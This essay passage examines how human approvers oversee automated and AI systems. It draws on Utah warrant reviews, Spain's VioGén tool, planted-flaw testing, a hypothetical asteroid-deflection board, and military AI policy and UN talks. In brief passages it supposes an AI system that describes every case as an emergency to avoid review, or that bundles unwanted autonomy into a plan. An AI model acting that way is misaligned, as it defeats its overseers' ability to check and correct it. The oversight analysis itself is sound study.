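American police usually need a judge to agree that they have good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime before they search a home or a phone. In Utah, officers apply through an electronic system that records when the judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved about 93% of them at the first attempt and 98% eventually. They took a median of three minutes and three seconds and decided about one in ten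 within a minute.

Review times are more revealing than the approval rate. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a request of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. To read it all, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute, while the average adult reads non-fiction at 238. Judges can skip standard wording, but de Figueiredo and colleagues describe this request as dense with facts. In another case, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant didn't identify the phone's owner, so its terms allowed police to take any phone that matched the description.

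A very short review time can show that a judge didn't read a file, but a long one can't show that she did, because the recorded time includes any breaks she takes. Moderate differences in time are also hard to interpret. After adjustment for other differences, judges who had worked as criminal defence lawyers finished more than two minutes faster than other judges. This may be because they were less careful or because they knew where to look.

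Refusals took a median of almost seven minutes, compared with less than three for approvals. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Judges may also spend some of the extra time typing, since they have to give a reason when they refuse.

Differences between reviewers are another useful sign. Some Utah judges approved almost every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If they received similar applications, at least one group was making many mistakes. But police officers said in interviews that they often held an application until a judge they preferred came on duty, so the applications may not have been similar. An organisation could avoid this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random.

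Nobody knows how many of the applications should have been refused. The researchers read 231 of the approved ones and found several with little basis for a search. They couldn't check whether the refusals were right, because Utah's agencies delete rejected applications after a few weeks or months. Wrong approvals are rarely discovered either, because defence lawyers seldom challenge a warrant in court. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that one judge had seen two such challenges in six years.

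De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the judges are not simply rubber-stamping warrants but work too fast to catch the less obvious flaws. The evidence supports the first claim well, because a judge who approved every warrant unread would never refuse one. The second claim is likely true, but the evidence for it is a small number of bad warrants.

### When people keep the machine's score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and a system called VioGén assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she receives. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the system's assessment in 95% of cases and concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation.

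The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. It predates VioGén-2, the version in use since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and Spanish newspapers have reported that staff there also rarely depart from its result.

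Like an approval rate, the 95% has several possible explanations. An officer keeps the level if she would have chosen it herself, if she never thought about it, or if she would have lowered it but wasn't allowed to. Police could distinguish these cases by having officers write down their own assessment before they see the computer's.

Eticas also cites research that found officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload. This is stronger evidence of deference than the 95% figure, because a heavier workload doesn't make the system more accurate. If the cases were otherwise similar, officers probably agreed with it more often because they thought less about each case.

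An officer who keeps the computer's assessment also accepts its designers' choices. The designers set the boundaries between risk levels partly so that the number of women at each level would match the protection the police could afford. A "low risk" rating therefore partly reflects a budget, and an officer who checks only whether the questionnaire is accurate won't notice this.

Counting how often people change the result is a start, but it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. A board that rejects 30 proposals at random changes as many outcomes as one that rejects the 30 bad ones. To tell the two boards apart, an organisation needs to know what share of the overrides were right and what share of the AI's mistakes people corrected. A board that corrects one glaring mistake and misses 29 others scores 100% on the first measure and about 3% on the second.

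Both measures require knowing later what the right answer was, which can be impossible. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk level, the police watch her home and her former partner stays away. The protection may have kept him away, or he may never have intended to come. Researchers could find out by withholding protection from some women at random, but this would be indefensible.

If an officer leaves a woman's risk rating at low and her partner then attacks her, the mistake is much easier to see. But the Spanish government has not published comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to let outsiders audit its algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

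The board in the constructed case could more easily learn whether the asteroid was going to hit. If it refused the mission, it would see what happened. If it approved, the approaching spacecraft would measure the asteroid's position very precisely, and astronomers could probably work out where the asteroid would have gone. But one result can't settle whether the board decided well, because launching on a 10% chance of impact may have been right even if the asteroid was always going to miss.

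### Planting flaws

An organisation can test its reviewers without waiting to learn which real proposals were flawed. It slips a deliberately flawed proposal, called a seeded error, into review and checks whether the reviewers catch it. Anthropic's vendor did this when it replaced a permission prompt with a dangerous command. Airports also use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

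Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real flaws reviewers miss. Suppose an organisation plants 10 flaws, and its reviewers catch six of them along with 12 real flaws. If real flaws are as hard to spot as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 60% of the real flaws too, so there were about 20 and the reviewers missed about eight.

A board could catch every planted flaw by refusing everything, so the organisation also has to count how often the board refuses sound proposals. Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, combines the two rates. It assumes that each proposal leaves the board with some level of suspicion and that the board refuses when this passes a certain point. Flawed proposals cause more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The index d′ ("d-prime") measures how far apart their averages are, in standard deviations:

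d′ = z(share of flawed proposals refused) − z(share of sound proposals refused).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 10% becomes about −1.28. A board that refuses 60% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5.

| Flawed proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|
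| 84% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 21% | 1% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |

The boards in the first three rows are equally good at telling flawed proposals from sound ones, and differ only in how suspicious they must be before they refuse. The boards in the last two rows can't tell them apart at all, although one of them catches 60% of the flawed proposals. A voting rule that makes refusal easier will usually lead a board to refuse more sound proposals as well as more flawed ones, so an organisation that looked only at the flawed proposals caught might mistake a stricter board for a more perceptive one.

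The index gives all mistakes the same weight, but some do more harm than others. The best of the three rows might be the third for an asteroid mission and the first for a missile strike.

Planted flaws have practical problems as well. A test with few of them gives only a rough estimate. If a board catches 6 out of 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and even with 60 out of 100 the range is 50% to 69%. The flaws must also resemble real ones. An organisation that plants only wrong dates will learn only whether its reviewers check dates. Someone also has to make sure that planted proposals are not carried out if the reviewers approve them.

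Testing also changes how people behave. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A board that meets many planted flaws will probably look harder than it normally does, so its score will overstate how many flaws it usually catches. It may still be worth continuing to plant flaws, because they keep the board looking harder.

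Most planted flaws are errors in the material the board reviews, but testers can also leave something out, such as the option of waiting. If nobody on the board asks about waiting, the testers learn that the board depends on the system for its options as well as its facts.

### One launch in ten years

Most of these measures require many decisions, and the constructed board may make only one in a decade. At that rate, if 1 proposal in 20 is flawed, the board will wait 200 years on average for its first flawed one. Until then, an excellent board could have the same record as a useless one.

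Rehearsals are the most direct solution. Suppose the board reviews four imaginary missions a year for ten years, 20 with planted flaws and 20 without. If it refused 12 of the flawed proposals, its true catch rate would probably be between 39% and 78%. That range is too wide to show whether the board is slightly better than another, but it would rule out a rate as low as one in ten. The 20 sound proposals would give a similarly rough estimate of how often the board refuses missions it should approve.

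Business schools have long used a rehearsal of this kind called Carter Racing, in which students decide whether to enter a car in a race on a cold day after several engine failures. Students don't know that the numbers come from the Challenger launch. Many groups choose to race, and few ask for the temperatures of the races without failures, which would show them the danger. An observer who recorded only a group's vote would miss that nobody had asked for those temperatures, which is more useful to know.

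A rehearsal can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real launch. Members aren't afraid for a city and no rocket is waiting, so they may find it easier to refuse. It is safer to tell the board that it is taking part in an exercise, but not which proposals are flawed, than to make it believe the exercise is real. NORAD's false alarm over test data in 1979 suggests that such deception would be reckless.

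After a real vote, investigators can reconstruct how the board reached its decision if they have the system's first draft, the final plan, the members' questions and the answers, any new measurements, and a log of which files each member opened. If the plan changed because a member asked a question, the board had some influence, even if it then approved the plan seven to none. If nothing changed, the plan may simply have been good already.

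The record should include evidence that the board never saw. In 2020 the US Justice Department's inspector general compared approved surveillance applications with the FBI's supporting files and found errors or unsupported statements in all 25 that could be checked this way. The department later judged only a few of the errors serious. The judges who had approved the applications couldn't have found most of the errors by reading more carefully. *Introducing Independence to the FISC* (Chin, 2021) proposes a permanent independent advocate for the surveillance court and suggests auditing applications after approval.

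Investigators who know how a mission ended will find it hard to judge the vote fairly. An organisation could have reviewers assess the file before the launch, or give it afterwards to people who don't know the result.

The record shows what the board did with the evidence it had, but not whether it would also have approved a worse proposal. To test that, somebody has to ask the members what evidence would lead them to refuse. Each member could answer privately before the vote. For example, one might write that she would refuse if a second observatory put the chance of impact below 1%, and the organisers could then check whether anyone had asked a second observatory.

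People may be wrong about what would change their minds, and a member who has read nothing can still write down a sensible condition. An experiment would be more reliable. The organisers could recruit 20 panels of seven people with backgrounds similar to the board's, then give ten panels the real briefing and ten a version in which the orbit is calculated from two nights of bad observations. If nine panels approved the sound mission and only two approved the flawed one, people like the board's members could evidently use the briefing to tell a sound mission from a flawed one. If eight approved the flawed one, the board's own approval would be weak evidence that the orbit was sound.

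This would take 140 people and perhaps a day of their time, a small effort compared with a space mission. The experiment would still only test people who resemble the board, and the seven actual members might be sharper or lazier. But the organisers could run it during the 30-day window, while the board still had time to ask for a better briefing.

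## Arrangements that give the approvers more power

If a rehearsal shows that a board would probably approve a flawed mission, the organisation that appointed the board can change how it works. The main changes cost little compared with a spacecraft, but most take time and some create new problems.

### Judging before the recommendation arrives

If all seven board members read the same recommendation before they have thought about the matter, they may not form independent judgements. In the constructed case, the organisers could hold back the AI system's recommendation for a day. Before seeing it, each member would write down how likely an impact would have to be for her to approve a launch, and what she would want to know before voting.

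Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a similar idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrate in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these obstacles, which researchers call cognitive forcing, than when they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

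Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. But people who record an answer first may still abandon it. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' missile experiments identified each target before hearing the robot's answer, and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

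So members should commit themselves only on questions where they have something to add. A member who guesses at the orbit and then defends her guess against a better calculation makes the board less accurate. But if she writes down that she would launch at 1%, she has her own standard and will notice when the system recommends launching at 0.5%.

Somebody also has to write the neutral summary that members read on the first day. If the AI system writes it, the exercise loses most of its value.

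### Explanations that people can check

When a system explains its recommendations, people can become more likely to trust the wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test. Their AI was about as accurate as the participants, and people who used it did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

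Vasconcelos and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did the most to keep people from accepting a wrong exit when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. Participants also relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake.

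The two papers are compatible. A highlighted route through a maze is a kind of proof, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall, but readers usually can't test a paragraph of fluent reasons without doing much of the original work themselves.

For the constructed board, the most useful explanation might be a prediction of the asteroid's position in the sky tomorrow night, which an observatory could check. This is a weak test, since an orbit could be accurate enough for tomorrow and still badly wrong about an impact years away. But it would expose a gross error and take only an hour of telescope time.

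### A second analysis from the raw data

A board that depends on one system for all its analysis can't catch that system's mistakes. The organisation could instead send the original images and their times to a separate team on the day of the alarm. The team would calculate its own orbit and file the result before seeing the system's. Independent evidence of this kind let officers dismiss NORAD's false alarms, and in the persuasion example it made the board right more often.

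Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version was very reliable. But in a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated, because different programmers had found some of the same cases difficult.

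Suppose the AI system's orbit is badly wrong 5% of the time, and the team overlooks a wrong orbit 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, a wrong orbit goes unnoticed in 0.5% of cases. If half of the wrong orbits have a cause that also misleads the team every time, such as a telescope with a slow clock, the figure rises to about 2.8%. A second team still helps, but it helps much more if it also uses a different telescope. A second AI system built on the same underlying model would probably help less than either.

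The team also costs money in years when nothing happens, and its skills may fade. Planetary defence largely avoids this problem because astronomers calculate asteroid orbits every week anyway. Disagreement between the two analyses is harder to handle, because the board's members can't tell which group of experts is right. They could agree beforehand that a large disagreement triggers a new measurement, unless the window is about to close.

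### An outsider's plan, and the case for waiting

The organisation could weaken the AI system's agenda power by paying an engineer outside the project to draft at least one other plan and write the strongest case against launching this month. In the earlier example, the board approved six spacecraft, though it wanted three, because nobody had proposed a plan with three.

The outsider would work faster with a list of the options the system had rejected. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes that American military contracts require automated systems to record the options they considered and the score each received, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision afterwards. If the board had the same record before the vote, it might discover that waiting two weeks had scored almost as well as launching.

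Experiments give this arrangement some support. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had some groups work on a business problem by seeking consensus, while in other groups some members had to attack the proposal or develop an opposing one. The groups with built-in conflict made better recommendations, but the consensus groups were happier with their work and more willing to keep working together. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) reported that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate. So if a board member has real doubts about the launch, the outsider may help more by developing those doubts with her than by inventing objections.

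A good advocate can also talk a board out of a mission it needs. The organisers could reduce this risk by asking both sides to state what new observation would prove them wrong.

### Whole plans instead of single steps

Users of Claude Code seem to consider whole plans more carefully than requests to approve single actions. The hypothetical board could likewise approve the whole mission once, from launch to collision, rather than vote on each engine firing. Its approval would cover the circumstances in which controllers must steer the craft away.

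When a board must accept or reject a plan as a whole, the proposer can attach something the board dislikes to something it needs. Suppose the board values a mission at 10, but the plan also lets the AI system command the spacecraft without controllers on the ground, which the board counts as a loss of 4. The board will approve the plan because 6 is better than nothing, though it would get the full 10 if it could remove the second part. Members therefore need the right to remove parts of a plan, and an engineer who can tell them which parts the mission can do without.

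### A minimum review time

The board relies on the AI system to judge how urgent the decision is, so it may hurry on the system's advice. A rule could forbid any vote within, say, five days of the briefing. In the constructed case, the separate team and the outsider could work at the same time during the first week. The board could then receive everything on day 8 and vote on day 13, while engineers prepare the rocket. More than two weeks of the window would remain.

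Extra time helps only if people use it to gather new evidence, which NASA and Thiokol did not do on the night before Challenger's last flight. The rule also needs an exception for real emergencies, and someone other than the AI system should decide when that exception applies. Otherwise a system whose scoring rule favours approvals could avoid review by describing every case as an emergency.

If the window were three days instead of 30, the board would have time for very little of this. It would have to do most of the work in quiet years, by choosing its thresholds, arranging telescope access and commissioning alternative plans for typical asteroids.

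### Conditions and an expiry date

A board that votes on day 13 for a launch on day 28 doesn't know what the circumstances will be at launch. It could make its approval lapse if the probability of impact fell below 1%, if engineers changed the spacecraft by more than an agreed amount, or if the launch had not happened by day 30. If a board had approved a mission against asteroid 2024 YR4 when the probability of impact was highest, the first of these conditions would have ended that approval within five days.

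Other approvers already set such limits. American federal officers must normally carry out a search warrant within 14 days. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* points out that commanders can authorise an autonomous weapon for one area, one type of target and a limited period. These practices show that expiry dates are workable, but there seems to be no experiment on whether they improve decisions.

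An approval can also expire by accident, perhaps because a storm delays the rocket until day 31. Like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, a board that must renew its approval on the last day faces a terrible alternative if it refuses. Scheduling the renewal vote several days before the expiry date would be safer. As with a recall, the evidence for cancelling should not come only from the AI system.

### Whether approval at the end is the right safeguard

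All these arrangements try to strengthen the board's vote. Several writers on military AI think human authority should come earlier than a final vote, through advance control, in which people set goals, limits and conditions before the system runs and do not approve each act.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI asks someone to approve a particular strike, it is far too late. According to a summary in Developments Today, this is because the software has already shaped the picture of the battlefield and narrowed the options. This is another example of agenda power. They propose building the commander's intentions and limits into the software so that these shape which options it generates. The main difficulty, according to the summary, is that intentions are hard to translate into code, can be ambiguous, and may change during a battle.

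In an article for the Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro gives the example of an operator who sees a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. Most white vans are harmless, so the operator looks at how it moves, when it appears and what it is near. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a person, designers could in principle include them in a model. Somebody must still decide how many harmless vans the military will risk attacking to avoid missing a dangerous one. He wants that decision made in advance, with political and legal accountability, because tired people under fire will each decide differently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in its pattern of attacks, but would not second-guess each decision.

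Critics reply that every battle is different, so no model can have enough examples to learn from. Santoro answers that a situation too strange for a system with large amounts of data will probably also defeat one person under extreme time pressure. He limits this claim to people who know no more than the system does. At Minab, an officer with a recent photograph would have known something missing from the database.

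Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon in advance, even if nobody can guide or stop it after release. He compares such weapons to a thermostat set to 72°F, which turns the heating on and off without his input while he still controls the temperature. He then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns how warm he feels and that he can adjust only in the morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood says that he still controlled the thermostat and is at fault for not thinking ahead. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which a person offloads it, and argues that the first kind can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching.

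Wood is persuasive about blame, but the colleague is still cold, and a person who is responsible for failing to foresee a problem can be unable to do anything about it once it happens. Anyone who cares mainly about preventing the harm has a reason to want somebody in the room who can turn the heating up. The constructed system is also a poor example of an extended will, because if the board has set no threshold or goal before the alarm arrives, there is no will for the system to extend.

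The opposing view is that no general rule can replace judgement about each case. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the laws of war require people to judge such things as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It argues that a statistical inference can't replace that judgement, especially if the person applying the law can't see how unreliable the inference is. The briefing calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until stronger rules exist.

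Both sides agree that an officer with twenty seconds to decide is a poor safeguard. Santoro concludes that the important decisions should move to an earlier stage, while Human Rights Watch concludes that the military should slow down, because an attacker who chooses a faster method can't use the lack of time as an excuse. They disagree partly about whether the speed of war is a fact to plan around or a choice that commanders can change. They also discuss somewhat different systems, since Wood defends fully autonomous weapons and this briefing covers only software that supports human decisions.

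### A launch that happens once

The constructed case is a hard test for both views. The monitoring that Santoro recommends would do little here, because operators can't see a pattern of launches change when there is only one launch. His other proposal works better because the board can decide years ahead how bad a missed impact is compared with a needless mission, and engineers can test the resulting rule on thousands of simulated asteroids, far more than seven people could review in rehearsals.

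Whether the board should be free to depart from that rule depends on how often situations arise that the rule's drafters did not foresee. Suppose the rule is right in every situation they foresaw and wrong in every other. Suppose the board corrects 60% of the rule's mistakes but wrongly departs from it in 5% of the cases where the rule is right.

| Unforeseen situations per 100 | Right if everyone follows the rule | Right if the board may depart from it |
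|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 94 |
| 5 | 95 | 93 |
| 10 | 90 | 92 |
| 20 | 80 | 88 |

On these figures, the board's judgement is worth having if more than about 8 situations in 100 are unforeseen. Nobody has yet deflected an asteroid that threatened the Earth, so the first launch rule would probably fail to cover more situations than that. A military with thousands of earlier strikes to study could write better rules, but only if it investigates its mistakes and acts on what it finds.

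Supporters of Synthesized Command and Control would probably want a person to approve the launch too. An article from the INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends human approval for "commitment-sensitive decisions", and a rocket launch seems a very clear example.

Human Rights Watch's argument about time also applies, though less directly. The asteroid's orbit determines the date of impact, but people can make the launch window shorter than it needs to be. If the board has only 30 days because nobody kept a rocket ready, the organisation is partly to blame for the hurry. But a moratorium like the one proposed for targeting would make little sense here, because it could stop the board from acting on the only warning it had.

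The board should set its values and limits in a rule before the alarm, and vote only on facts that weren't foreseen when the rule was written. This is hard because a member who dislikes the result can always claim that something unforeseen has happened. The board could require her to name the new fact in writing.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have mostly described human oversight in general terms, though Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is among the more detailed provisions. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit applicants or sort job candidates, and requires designers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

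The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. This is a modest demand, since people can know about a bias and still have it. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule is much closer to the arrangements that have some experimental support, as long as the second person doesn't already know what the first concluded.

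These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Space Review reports that the obligations took full effect on 2 August 2026, but that was the original date.

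The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 wouldn't cover a European version of Maven used only by the armed forces. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the constructed board either, because asteroid deflection is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood explains that, among other things, trained operators must be able to understand the weapon readily, see its status, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off.

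Experts disagree about how much human involvement the directive requires. Another article from the INSS says it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. Santoro says it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force. His reading fits the text better, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and sets conditions for building it. Neither reading covers software such as Maven. A system that only recommends targets to an officer is probably not a weapon in the directive's sense, even if the officer approves everything it recommends.

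The word "appropriate" in the directive lets the Pentagon demand more judgement for a strike in a city than for shooting down a drone at sea. It also makes violations hard to identify, because an inspector who finds that an officer spent ten seconds on a target can't tell from the directive whether that was enough.

Many other countries want a firmer standard. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. He said little about what it required, and Wood argues that some later versions would in effect ban autonomous weapons. UN negotiators now generally use "context-appropriate human judgment and control", apparently because some governments found the older phrase too political. The International Committee of the Red Cross still used the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons*, a statement from November 2026.

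At UN talks in March 2026, more than 70 countries supported a binding standard using one phrase or the other. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgement where it matters, that no single threshold suits every weapon, and that talk of controlling machines can distract from holding commanders accountable.

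An officer can act with good faith and care and still approve a target that he had no practical way to check. Meeting a standard of control would depend on whether he could have changed the outcome, which is closer to a test of real authority. The Lieber Institute's article warns that the American standard may become a formality without additions such as minimum review protocols.

### Five seconds

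Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must react instantly would be exempt.

The group bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a study of drivers in automated cars. In less than about three seconds, people can't form even a basic picture of what is happening, and after about seven, extra time adds little. Choosing a target is a different task from watching a road, so these figures are only a rough guide. It is also unclear why five seconds would be enough, given another claim in the same paper. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the operator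 had less than ten seconds, and the group says nobody can properly assess and override a recommendation in such a short time.

The group concedes that time is necessary but not sufficient, and describes five seconds as the lower end of what might work. The rule's more important effect may be to shift the burden of justification, since a commander who wants less human review would have to explain why to Congress, whereas now an officer who wants more has to argue for it.

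Five seconds per target would hardly slow a campaign like the one in Iran, even if the rule covered target lists. At 340 targets a day, the required time would total about 28 minutes a day. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender suggested, which is four times the required minimum.

The same paper suggests a check that might help approvers more. Suppliers would have to document an AI system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon bought it. The group reports that Maven's image recognition was first trained on footage of the Middle East and was little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. A reviewer who knew that would have had good reason to distrust the system in Ukraine, no matter how long she had to decide.

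### The UN talks in November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. At the 2021 review conference, which is held every five years, members failed to open negotiations on a new treaty. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel in *Killer Robots* (2021).

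They met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

Early on 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of talks to develop rules, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so each can veto a decision, as a board member can under a one-objection rule. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference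 replaced it with "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

A group of government experts will now draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. Some observers want those states to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could agree on a much stricter standard of human control, but it wouldn't bind the countries that refused to join.
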